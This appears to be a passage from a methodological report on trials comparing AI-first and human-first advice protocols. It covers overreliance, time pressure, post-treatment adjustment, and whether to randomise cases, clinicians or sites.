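An older experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern, but its participants remained much more vulnerable to bad advice. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the cases. The researchers tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, including the human-first design, and pooled all three in their main analysis.

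| How people got the AI's suggestion | Chose the right ingredient to remove, all cases | Same, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| With cognitive forcing (three designs pooled) | 57% | 27% |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those cases. Across all cases, forcing made almost no difference. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from answering first. For complete answers, which needed both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

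### How often the AI has to be wrong

In Yan's trial, half the advice was misleading. A hospital would hardly install an AI that bad, so the average over Yan's cases is a poor guide to which order a hospital should choose. The four accuracies can be reweighted for a different error rate, however. If *w* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, then:

human-first accuracy = 65.2 × (1 − *w*) + 53.5 × *w*

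AI-first accuracy = 66.2 × (1 − *w*) + 37.3 × *w*

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

human-first advantage = 17.2 × *w* − 1.0

The two orders are equally accurate when *w* is 1.0 ÷ 17.2, or about 6%. AI-first is more accurate when the AI is wrong less often than that, and human-first when it is wrong more often. The table rounds each advantage after subtracting.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Human-first | AI-first | Human-first advantage |
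|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 66.2% | −1.0 |
| 10% | 64.0% | 63.3% | +0.7 |
| 20% | 62.9% | 60.4% | +2.4 |
| 50% | 59.4% | 51.8% | +7.6 |

The general rule is easier to see in terms of two quantities. Let *L* be what human-first loses when the advice is correct and *G* what it gains when the advice is wrong. Then:

break-even error rate = *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Yan estimated *G* fairly well but *L* very poorly. The raw percentages show a one-point loss, but Yan's main analysis also adjusts for how well participants did before the trial. It compares odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. With correct advice, the human-first odds were 0.82 times the AI-first odds, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13.

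An accuracy of 66.2% corresponds to odds of about 1.96. Multiplying those odds by 0.82 and converting back gives a human-first accuracy of roughly 62%, so *L* would be about 4.5 points and the break-even rate would rise from 6% to about 22%. At the lower end of the interval, *L* is about 12 points and the break-even rate is 43%. At the upper end, human-first is better even when the advice is correct, so there is no break-even rate. These conversions are approximate, but they show that the 6% figure is very uncertain. In the hypothetical trial with 240 clinicians, where the AI is wrong on two cases in ten, Yan's results are compatible with either order being better.

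Buçinca and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the overall accuracies imply that when the advice was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was correct and raised it by 19 when the advice was wrong, so it would break even if the AI were wrong about 21% of the time. This estimate is also rough, because it pools the three forcing designs and depends on rounded percentages.

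Reweighting also assumes that people would respond to wrong advice the same way if it were rarer. Someone who has seen the AI make one mistake in 50 cases may well check it less than someone who has seen six in 12. If so, AI-first accuracy on the wrong-advice cases could fall below 37.3%, and human-first accuracy could fall too.

Another assumption is that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Yan's swapped versions made this true by design. A real AI may fail on the same unusual cases that confuse clinicians, and their first answers would then offer less protection against its mistakes. The calculation also counts every error equally, but a hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of average accuracy if it made doctors less likely to miss a pulmonary embolism because of a wrong recommendation.

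### Experts who keep their first answer

Yan's student teachers changed their minds fairly often. Experienced professionals may not, which would make human-first more costly whenever the AI is right.

Fogliato and colleagues assigned 24 veterinary radiologists to an AI-first group and a human-first group, balanced for experience. Only 19 completed the task, 11 in the AI-first group and 8 in the human-first group. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions. Even when they had disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their decisions.

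Final decisions matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. That small gap is somewhat misleading, because most of the 33 findings are absent from any given X-ray and everyone agrees that they are. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should have been nearly alike apart from the flag. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the human-first group. The flag therefore seems to have influenced both groups, but much more strongly when radiologists saw it from the start.

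This extra influence made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% with AI-first and 90% with human-first, compared with 94% for the AI alone. For the findings with the clearest right answers, the direction depended on the AI:

| AI's assessment | AI-first accuracy | Human-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 94% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 66% |

This matches the pattern in Yan's trial, though 19 radiologists are too few to establish it. The standard errors on the bottom row are 2 and 4 points, about as large as the difference. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. AI-first radiologists described the AI's help as useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the human-first group. This suggests that experts who have already reached a conclusion may find little use in a second opinion.

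*The Devil's Advocate* attributes such resistance to professional identity. It describes a crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) each diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos under both conditions, in random order. Human-first led to useful reflection on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance on difficult ones, where advice that contradicts a recorded diagnosis may feel like a challenge to the doctor's authority. AI-first provoked less resistance but carried a risk of automation bias on simpler cases.

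If that pattern holds more widely, a single average could hide opposite effects on easy and difficult cases. Trials with the same AI and participants might favour different orders depending on how difficult their cases were. The pattern would also complicate the calculation from Yan's figures, because both *L* and *G* would vary with difficulty.

### When the AI reads a mammogram first

Some studies use "AI-first" and "human-first" for a different comparison. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the first radiologist with an AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each second reader, about half the cases came with marks from the AI and the rest with marks from another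 radiologist, in random order. The second reader then accepted, dismissed or added marks.

In both conditions, the second reader saw someone else's marks before recording a decision. The marks came from the AI in one condition, which this report classes as AI-first, and from a colleague in the other, which involved no AI. No radiologist recorded a judgement and then saw the AI's, so the study cannot show whether that order is better.

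Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 71.5% of cancer-free breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, and the second readers did not catch all of its mistakes. A stricter threshold for marking a breast as suspicious could have changed this result even with the same reading order.

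Second readers did not defer to the AI more than to colleagues, however. When Sossavi and colleagues compared cases with equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but some of its errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those over benign masses. Random assignment balanced the women's mammograms between the conditions, but the AI and human first readers could still make different kinds of error.

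Scrutiny also had a cost. Second readers dismissed 13 correct cancer marks from the AI and none from other radiologists.

Sossavi and colleagues also randomised whether the second reader knew who had made the marks. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. If participants in one arm of an advice-order trial were more aware than those in the other that the advice came from an AI, that difference alone could change how often they accepted it.

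### Student teachers two weeks later

If AI systems give wrong advice less often, the immediate case for human-first protocols will probably weaken. The case for them would then depend more on whether they preserve unassisted skill.

Yan tested this about two weeks after the main session by inviting participants to judge six new classroom cases without AI. Among the 192 who did so and had passed the earlier checks, average accuracy was 47.2% in the human-first arm, 45.2% in the no-AI arm and 40.8% in the AI-first arm. Taken at face value, these figures give a skilling effect of about +2 points for human-first and −4 for AI-first.

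The data are too imprecise to show which order leaves people better at deciding alone. The difference between the two AI arms was 6.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 14.4, so human-first might have left people 14 points better or very slightly worse. The test had only six cases, so a single answer changed a participant's score by almost 17 points. Dropout adds uncertainty. Among participants who had passed the earlier checks, 12 of the 76 in the AI-first arm had no later score, compared with 4 of the 72 in the human-first arm. The ranking of the three arms changes if everyone who missed the test is assumed to have answered correctly.

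Even a precise result would be hard to interpret as deskilling. Participants had used the AI on only 12 cases, hardly enough to form a habit of relying on it. Half of its recommendations contained a plausible teaching error, and nobody told participants which. If AI-first participants really did worse two weeks later, they may have remembered some of the bad advice as good practice. That would be a harmful effect of the protocol, but not a loss of skill through lack of use, and it might not occur with an AI that was usually right.

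## Time pressure and other differences that come with the order

Yan's two AI arms differed in more than the timing of the advice, as do the arms of almost any trial of advice order. Human-first participants often spend longer on each case and look at it twice, and some AI systems receive the participant's answer along with the case. If human-first participants do better, any of these differences could be the reason. Trattner points out that, in general, randomising the interface shows the effect of the whole package but not which part produced it.

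Extra time is an especially common confound. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's priorities. The chatbot groups spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the main phase, while the comparison group spent 9.1. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra time.

### How time limits affect the use of advice

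In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. Each person worked through four blocks of students in random order, with a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated increase was about 1 percentage point per extra second (interval 0.1 to 1.8), so disagreement fairly clearly rose with time, but the size of the increase is uncertain. For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit.

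The effect was smaller among pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI, and had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one from the AI in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference rests on very few estimates. Rosbach and colleagues also note that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one.

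*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another pathology experiment, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks. Under time pressure, experts' use of the AI's advice depended less on how close it was to their own estimate. If this holds generally, it could weaken the human-first protocol, because a recorded first answer protects people only if they compare the advice with it.

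*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested time pressure within a human-first protocol. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. In one condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. When the advice included a written explanation, people under this limit were significantly worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. They averaged about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the conditions without a limit. Haduong and Smith attribute the drop to rushing, so a time limit can change behaviour even when people have time left.

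Each of these experiments used only one advice order or always ran the AI round last. They show that time pressure matters, but not whether it changes which order is better.

### Three ways to handle time

A trial of advice order can limit the time per case, fix the length of the session, or let people take as long as they like and record the time they use. Each choice gives a different estimand.

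| Approach | What is the same in both arms | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per case | Maximum time for each case | Effect of the order when no case can take longer than the limit |
| Fixed session | Total working time | Effect of the protocol on what people get done in that time |
| Free time, recorded | Number of cases | Effect of the protocol when people choose their own pace |

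A time limit per case suits decisions that have a real deadline, as in an emergency department, but it affects the two protocols differently. With a 60-second limit, an AI-first clinician has the advice for the full minute, while a human-first clinician has to divide the minute between her first answer and her revision. If the limit is too short, she may never see the advice, and the trial will mostly compare AI with no AI. *Deciding Fast and Slow* used a stricter version, in which participants could not move on until the time ran out. This equalises the time per case, but it makes people wait when they have nothing left to consider.

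Setting no time limit is closest to ordinary work if clinicians normally set their own pace. However, volunteers in a study may be willing to spend longer on each case than clinicians with a full waiting room.

A fixed session resembles a shift, but it gives the faster arm more cases. Suppose AI-first clinicians take 5 minutes per case and get 80% right, while human-first clinicians take 6 minutes and get 84% right. In an hour:

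| | Cases | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Human-first | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Human-first is more accurate per case, but AI-first produces more decisions per hour, both correct and wrong. In the one-hour sessions that Everett and colleagues ran, AI-first doctors also completed more cases, averaging 4.0 each compared with 3.4 for human-first doctors.

The difference matters even more for long-run skill. With one such session a week for a year, AI-first clinicians would see 624 cases and human-first clinicians 520. If unassisted skill then differed between the arms, the 104 extra cases could be part of the reason. The hypothetical trial of 240 clinicians avoids this by giving everyone ten cases a week, but at the same speeds the human-first clinicians would spend almost nine more hours practising over the year. A trial can equalise the number of cases or the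 hours of practice, but not both unless it controls the time per case.

### Unfinished cases

When a fixed session ends, some people will be in the middle of a case. Dropping those cases can favour the slower arm because unfinished cases tend to be hard.

Suppose the order makes no difference to accuracy, and clinicians in both arms get 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right. Each clinician has finished four cases, half of them easy, and starts a fifth with ten minutes left. The fifth case is equally likely to be easy or hard. Everyone can finish an easy case in that time, but a hard one takes 9 minutes in the AI-first arm and 11 in the human-first arm. The AI-first clinicians therefore finish every fifth case, and the human-first clinicians finish only the easy ones. After dropping the unfinished cases, the averages are:

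AI-first accuracy = (5 × 70%) ÷ 5 = 70%

human-first accuracy = (4 × 70% + 0.5 × 90%) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 72%

The two-point advantage for human-first comes entirely from the missing hard cases. Scoring them as wrong would instead penalise the human-first arm for being slow. It is better to save whatever answer a participant has entered when time runs out, and to decide in advance how to score a human-first case that has a first answer but no revision.

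Everett and colleagues dropped 38 unfinished cases. They counted a case as unfinished only if it was the last in the session and the doctor had spent less than 30 seconds reviewing it. Since the cases came in random order and nobody had worked on the dropped ones for long, this rule probably caused little bias.

Coppock (2019) describes the same problem in an experiment that emailed election officials under different names. Officials replied to 70.5% of emails sent under non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those sent under Latino names. Comparing how friendly the replies were leaves out the officials who did not answer, and the sender's name affected who answered.

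### Why adjusting for time afterwards is a mistake

If human-first takes longer, adjusting for time in the analysis can create a false result, because the protocol causes some of the difference in time.

Suppose each arm contains 40 senior clinicians, who get 85% of cases right, and 40 trainees, who get 65% right. The order has no effect on accuracy, but human-first adds a minute to every case:

| | AI-first time | Human-first time | Accuracy in both arms |
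|---|---|---|---|
| Senior clinicians | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 85% |
| Trainees | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | 65% |

Both arms average 75%, which correctly shows no effect. Suppose an analyst compares only the clinicians who took 6 minutes per case. In the AI-first arm those are the trainees, and in the human-first arm they are the senior clinicians, so human-first appears to be 20 points better. A regression that controls for minutes per case gives the same false 20-point difference. Random assignment made the arms comparable as wholes, but not the subsets of clinicians who took 6 minutes.

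Adjusting for time can also hide a real effect. If human-first raised accuracy by 4 points only because it made people spend another minute on each case, a successful adjustment would reduce the estimated effect to zero. A hospital might then reject a protocol that would have improved its accuracy.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against controlling for anything the treatment could have changed, or using it to drop participants or define subgroups. In a trial of advice order, this rules out adjusting for the number of cases completed, confidence after seeing the advice, or how often participants followed the AI. FDA guidance for US drug trials repeats a similar caution from ICH's E9 guideline. Adjusting for participants' working speed before assignment is fine, because the protocol cannot have affected it.

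Excluding people who rushed through the main task also selects participants, after assignment, by how long they took. Yan did this, although the main finding held without the exclusions.

### Randomising the time limit as well as the order

A factorial design gives a sound answer to the question that adjustment gets wrong. The trial randomly assigns both the order and the time limit, so that some people use each order with a short limit and others use it with a long one. Researchers can then compare the two orders under the same limit without choosing participants by how long they took. They can also estimate the interaction, which is how much the effect of the order changes with the limit:

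interaction = (human-first − AI-first, short limit) − (human-first − AI-first, long limit)

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used a design of this kind with 316 people and a fixed 20-minute session. In each logic puzzle, participants chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of each AI group saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, and human-first participants had another 20 seconds to revise their answer. Overreliance here means following a wrong or inferior recommendation.

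| Measure | Timer | AI-first | Human-first | Human-first minus AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | No | 76 s | 79 s | +3 s |
| Time per puzzle | Yes | 41 s | 55 s | +14 s |
| Accuracy score | No | 77% | 79% | +2 |
| Accuracy score | Yes | 74% | 76% | +2 |
| Overreliance | No | 41% | 36% | −5 |
| Overreliance | Yes | 59% | 44% | −15 |

With the timer, AI-first participants were significantly faster than human-first ones and relied significantly more on poor advice. Without the timer, neither difference was significant. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changes how the two orders compare. That may be right, but this pattern of significance does not establish an interaction. Overreliance was 15 points lower in the human-first group with the timer and 5 points lower without it, which gives an interaction of −10 points. The reported standard errors imply an interval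 from about −27 to +7, so the data are also compatible with no interaction.

The timer did not equalise the time people spent either. They could run past zero, and human-first participants still took 14 seconds longer. The experiment therefore randomised time pressure but not time spent. Researchers who want to compare the orders at equal time need a fixed total that includes the revision. How they divide that total also matters. Swaroop and colleagues summarise an earlier human-first experiment by Cao and others, in which cutting revision time usually reduced reliance on the AI, while cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

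Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found a much clearer interaction in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. The essay scores were mainly counts of valid arguments and references to the documents.

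| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Early access beat late access by 1.9 points with a 10-minute limit, but late access led by 1.3 points with a 30-minute limit. The overall interaction was significant (p < 0.001), although the 1.3-point lead was not significant on its own. An experiment that tested only one of these limits could easily have led to a general recommendation that was wrong for the other.

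These conditions only approximate the AI-first and human-first protocols, because early users lost the chatbot after the first third of the session and late users did not have to record a judgement before getting it. In the 10-minute condition, late users had the chatbot for little more than three minutes, and 38% of them could not use it effectively. Much of the reversal may have occurred because the session was too short for late users to benefit from the chatbot.

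A factorial trial should give each person only one time limit. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off in alternating five-minute blocks. After working under the timer, people kept working quickly without it, so their later untimed blocks did not show how they would have behaved without pressure.

The main drawback is the sample size required. Dividing the 160 clinicians in the hypothetical trial's AI arms between two time limits would leave 40 in each combination of order and limit. If individual scores again have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 1.9 points for the difference between the orders, averaged over both limits, and 3.8 points for the interaction between order and time limit. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average difference would take four times as many clinicians. A separate short experiment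 on time pressure would be cheaper, but it could not show the effect on long-run skill.

### Matching the rest of the procedure

Some of the other differences are easier to remove. Human-first participants always get a second look at the case, which could improve their answers even if the advice were useless. Yan's review stage gave the other arms a second look too. With this stage, participants in every arm record two answers per case, and the main remaining difference is whether they see the advice before giving the first. But the added review makes the AI-first arm less like ordinary AI-first work, where people usually answer once.

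The steps after the advice should also be the same in both arms. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the chatbot could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's. Human-first doctors were meant to see it immediately after the AI's recommendations, while it was optional for AI-first doctors. A third of human-first doctors entered nothing into the chatbot beyond the required text, compared with 11% of AI-first doctors. The AI-first doctors' extra conversation may be an effect of the order, but the difference in when the table appeared came from the trial's design.

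Doctors in both arms should also see identical advice. Everett and colleagues found that the chatbot could give different doctors different diagnoses for the same case, so keeping the doctor's answers out of it is not enough. Researchers can avoid this by generating, checking and storing one recommendation per case in advance, as Yan did. However, doctors cannot ask a stored text questions. If the trial is testing a chatbot, a reasonable compromise is to open the chat with the same stored recommendation in both arms, allow questions afterwards and treat the resulting conversations as part of each protocol's effect.

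Advice should be equally likely to be wrong in either order, and on easy or hard cases. Rosbach and colleagues used a working algorithm, whose mistakes were realistic but may have been most frequent on images that people also find hard. Haduong and Smith instead chose equal numbers of reviews with correct and incorrect advice for each pressure condition. In the hypothetical trial, where two recommendations in ten are wrong, researchers could make five versions of each weekly set. Each case would have wrong advice in one version and correct advice in the other four, and 16 clinicians from each AI arm would get each version. The versions could contain one, two, two, two and three errors, so that clinicians do not learn to look for exactly two.

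The order of the cases matters because people get tired and because an early mistake by the AI can make them reluctant to use it. Swaroop and colleagues made the first two recommendations correct to avoid this reluctance. If everyone sees the cases in the same order, the two arms remain comparable, but the result may depend on that order, and a session of fixed length will always cut off the same cases. Rosbach and colleagues used a balanced Latin square, so that each image appeared equally often in every position.

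Feedback can teach participants about the task and the AI. Haduong and Smith gave none after the practice items, so that trust in the AI would stay the same between reviews. Over a year, withholding feedback would poorly reflect clinical work and remove one of the main ways people learn. The hypothetical trial therefore gives all arms the same feedback, which should come after the final decision. Human-first clinicians will still learn more about whether the AI helped them, because they can compare the correct answer with the one they gave before seeing the advice.

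### When the time saved is part of the effect

A hospital manager might object to this matching. If AI-first is faster, that is one reason to choose it, and a trial that makes both protocols take equally long removes that benefit. Trattner similarly notes that AI systems are valuable partly because they spare people unnecessary work.

At the speeds and scores Swaroop and colleagues found under the timer, an AI-first participant (41 seconds per puzzle, 74%) would earn about 65 points in an hour, and a human-first participant (55 seconds, 76%) about 50. If there are always more patients waiting, the faster protocol could do more good despite its slightly lower accuracy. If the number of patients is fixed, the benefit depends on what staff do with the time saved. The comparison also has to count the harm from wrong decisions.

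The objection is right for a manager choosing between two complete workflows. A trial meant to inform that choice should let each protocol take its natural time and report accuracy, time and errors together. Controlling the time instead helps explain why one protocol works better, which can also be useful to the manager. If human-first clinicians kept more of their skill only because they spent longer on each case, a hospital could get the same benefit by giving AI-first clinicians more time.

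For the hypothetical trial, the best choice is probably to keep ten cases a week, set no time limits and record the time spent on each case. If the budget allowed another arm, that arm could use the AI-first protocol with a minimum time per case, set to match the human-first average from a pilot study. A difference in skill between that arm and the human-first arm would then be hard to explain by time alone.

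## Assigning participants: unit and strata

A trial can randomly assign protocols to single cases, participants, group sessions or whole hospitals. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 189 assigned participants, 52 assigned individual decisions and 11 assigned groups of decision-makers. Another 21 compared people before and after they got the AI, without random assignment.

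Participants are usually the right unit to assign in a trial of long-run skill. Assigning single cases gives everyone the same history of AI use, and assigning hospitals takes far more people.

### Why single cases are the wrong unit for skill

If the hypothetical trial assigned each case separately, a clinician might follow the AI-first protocol on one case and the human-first protocol on the next. Each clinician would serve as her own comparison, so differences in ability would cancel out. But by month twelve, everyone would have used both protocols about equally, so their unassisted scores could not show which protocol had preserved more skill.

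Case-level assignment can also misestimate accuracy with the AI if seeing the AI on one case changes what a person does on another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise this concern about a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may ignore a score that comes with only half the cases but use one that comes with all of them.

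In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge who disagrees with the AI follows it with probability *b* + *a* × *s*, where *s* is the share of earlier cases that came with a score. Suppose *b* is 0.3, *a* is 0.4, and the AI recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than the judge would alone. The score then raises detention by:

- (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 20 = 10 points if it comes with half of each judge's cases
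- (0.3 + 0.4 × 1) × 20 = 14 points if it comes with all of a judge's cases

A trial that randomised cases would measure 10 points, but a court that used the score for every case would see 14. Raji and Liu also simulated this behaviour with the Dane County data. The method of assigning cases changed the estimated effect by up to tenfold for one group of defendants but hardly at all for another. Raji and Liu built the simulated judges to follow the model, so the results show only how serious the problem could be.

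The Dane County researchers tested for spillover between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with a score constant, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

Wang and Baiocchi work out what such adaptation does to estimates of accuracy. In their model of growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. After many cases, a case-level trial misestimates the global effect (AI on every case compared with no AI) by:

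bias = −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*

Here *p* is the share of cases assigned to AI and *μ* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct. *β* is how much a long history of using AI on every case raises the probability of agreeing with a recommendation, compared with having no such history. If *p* is 0.5, *μ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.2, the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, or −8 percentage points.

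The formula is easiest to follow for yes-or-no decisions. A person who agrees with the AI on a share *q* of cases is right on *μq* + (1 − *μ*)(1 − *q*) of them, assuming that agreement is equally likely whether the AI is right or wrong. Each extra point of agreement therefore adds 2*μ* − 1 points of accuracy, or 0.8 in the example. People who use AI on only half their cases develop only half of the extra agreement. Suppose clinicians working alone would match the AI on 60% of cases, and seeing a recommendation for the first time raises that to 70%:

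| Condition | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 58% | – |
| Cases with AI, when half of all cases have it | 80% | 74% | +16 |
| AI on every case | 90% | 82% | +24 |

Automation bias raises accuracy here because the AI is right nine times in ten. The case-level trial therefore underestimates the AI's benefit by 8 points.

Other kinds of adaptation produce different errors. Wang and Baiocchi also model alert fatigue, in which people agree with the AI less after seeing it make mistakes, and calibrated reliance, in which they learn when to trust it. With the same *p* and *μ*, and a *β* of the same size, case-level assignment would overestimate the benefit by 0.8 points under alert fatigue and underestimate it by 10 points under calibrated reliance. Researchers cannot simply correct for the bias, because they don't know beforehand how people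 will adapt.

All three models assume that AI use does not affect unassisted skill. If it does, the no-AI cases in a case-level trial will come from people whose skill has already changed, which adds another error. The models compare AI with no AI, not one advice order with another, but a similar problem seems likely when comparing advice orders. A clinician who has to write her own answer on half her cases may start forming one on the other half too, which would shrink the measured difference between the protocols.

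### When assigning cases is still the better choice

The main argument for case-level assignment is precision. Suppose 20 clinicians diagnose 40 cases each and get about 75% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between clinicians. If the trial assigns ten clinicians to each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, largely because one arm may happen to get the better clinicians. If it assigns cases instead, the standard error is about 3.0 points.

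A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth on average if it is precise enough. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error as √(bias² + standard error²). With *β* at 0.1, the bias in the example above would be 4 points:

| What the trial assigns | Total error, 20 clinicians | Total error, 200 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | √(4² + 3.0²) = 5.0 | √(4² + 0.9²) = 4.1 |
| Clinicians | 5.4 | 1.7 |

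Assigning cases is slightly better with 20 clinicians and much worse with 200, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias.

Wang and Baiocchi found the same trade-off in simulations of growing automation bias. Case-level assignment had the smaller total error until the trial had about 175 decision-makers when *β* was 0.2, about 833 when it was 0.1 and about 3,678 when it was 0.05. However, they compared case-level assignment with their stepped double wedge design, which uses only some of its participants to estimate the global effect. A plain trial that keeps each participant in one arm should need fewer decision-makers to achieve a smaller total error than case-level assignment.

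Case-level assignment is therefore reasonable for a short study of accuracy when few specialists are available, but it does not work for a study of long-run skill, however large.

### When colleagues influence each other

If a trial assigns individuals, colleagues in different arms can discuss their cases. In the hypothetical trial, an AI-first clinician could tell a human-first colleague the AI's answer. Wang and Baiocchi point out that colleagues can also change each other's opinion of an algorithm or compete for resources such as intensive-care beds. They suggest that such trials may need to assign whole sites, or other groups whose members have little contact with members of other groups.

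This is costly because people at the same site tend to resemble each other. The intracluster correlation, or ICC, measures how much. It is the variance between sites divided by the total variance, so it is 0 if sites do not differ at all and 1 if everyone at a site has the same score. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual formula for how many times larger a trial has to be when it assigns groups of *m* people:

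design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose the 240 clinicians come from 12 hospitals, with 20 at each:

| ICC | Design effect | Number of independently assigned clinicians with equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 202 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 123 |
| 0.33 | 7.27 | 33 |

An ICC of 0.05 cuts the trial's effective sample size almost in half and raises the standard error of the difference between two arms from 1.9 points to 2.6. Recruiting 20 more clinicians at each hospital would raise the effective sample size only from 123 to 163, while recruiting another 12 hospitals with 20 clinicians each would raise it to 246.

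The right ICC for diagnostic skill is uncertain. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 across 17 primary-care studies, and cites an earlier analysis with a median of 0.045. Those figures mostly describe patients' outcomes. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* notes that measures of how staff deliver care tend to have higher ICCs, and cites an upper quartile of 0.33 in maternity care. Clinicians trained in the same department may well diagnose alike, so 0.01 would be an optimistic assumption.

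Ivers, Halperin and colleagues (2012), in *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, report a recommended minimum of four clusters per arm, which a trial of twelve hospitals in three arms would only just meet.

Some leakage between colleagues can increase the required sample size less than assigning by site does. If a quarter of human-first clinicians always hear the AI's answer before writing their own, they are really following the AI-first protocol, and a true difference of 4 points would shrink to 3. Detecting 3 points takes (4 ÷ 3)², or about 1.8, times as many clinicians as detecting 4, which is slightly less than the design effect of 1.95 from assigning by site. But a larger sample would not correct the estimate, which would still be a point too small.

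Assigning by site makes sense when a department can run only one protocol at a time, for example because the AI's findings appear on a shared screen. The hypothetical trial uses written cases on clinicians' own computers, so it can assign individuals. It can limit leakage by giving clinicians the cases in different orders and asking in every unassisted test whether they have discussed any of the cases.

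### What happened when a trial assigned sessions

Everett and colleagues assigned whole sessions to each arm of their trial, which left the arms uneven, with 27 and 43 doctors. A facilitator began each session by demonstrating the workflow, which is easier if everyone present will follow the same one.

An uneven split is unsurprising with so few units. If a coin toss assigned each of 14 sessions of five doctors to an arm, the arms would be at least this uneven about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% if each of the 70 doctors had a separate coin toss.

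The unequal numbers did little harm by themselves, since they make the standard error only about 3% larger than two arms of 35 would. The make-up of the arms is a bigger concern:

| Characteristic | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 56% | 56% |
| From Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center | 56% | 35% |
| From Columbia | 15% | 30% |
| From Stanford | 7% | 21% |
| Used generative AI at least weekly | 33% | 42% |
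| Used it less than once a month | 33% | 16% |

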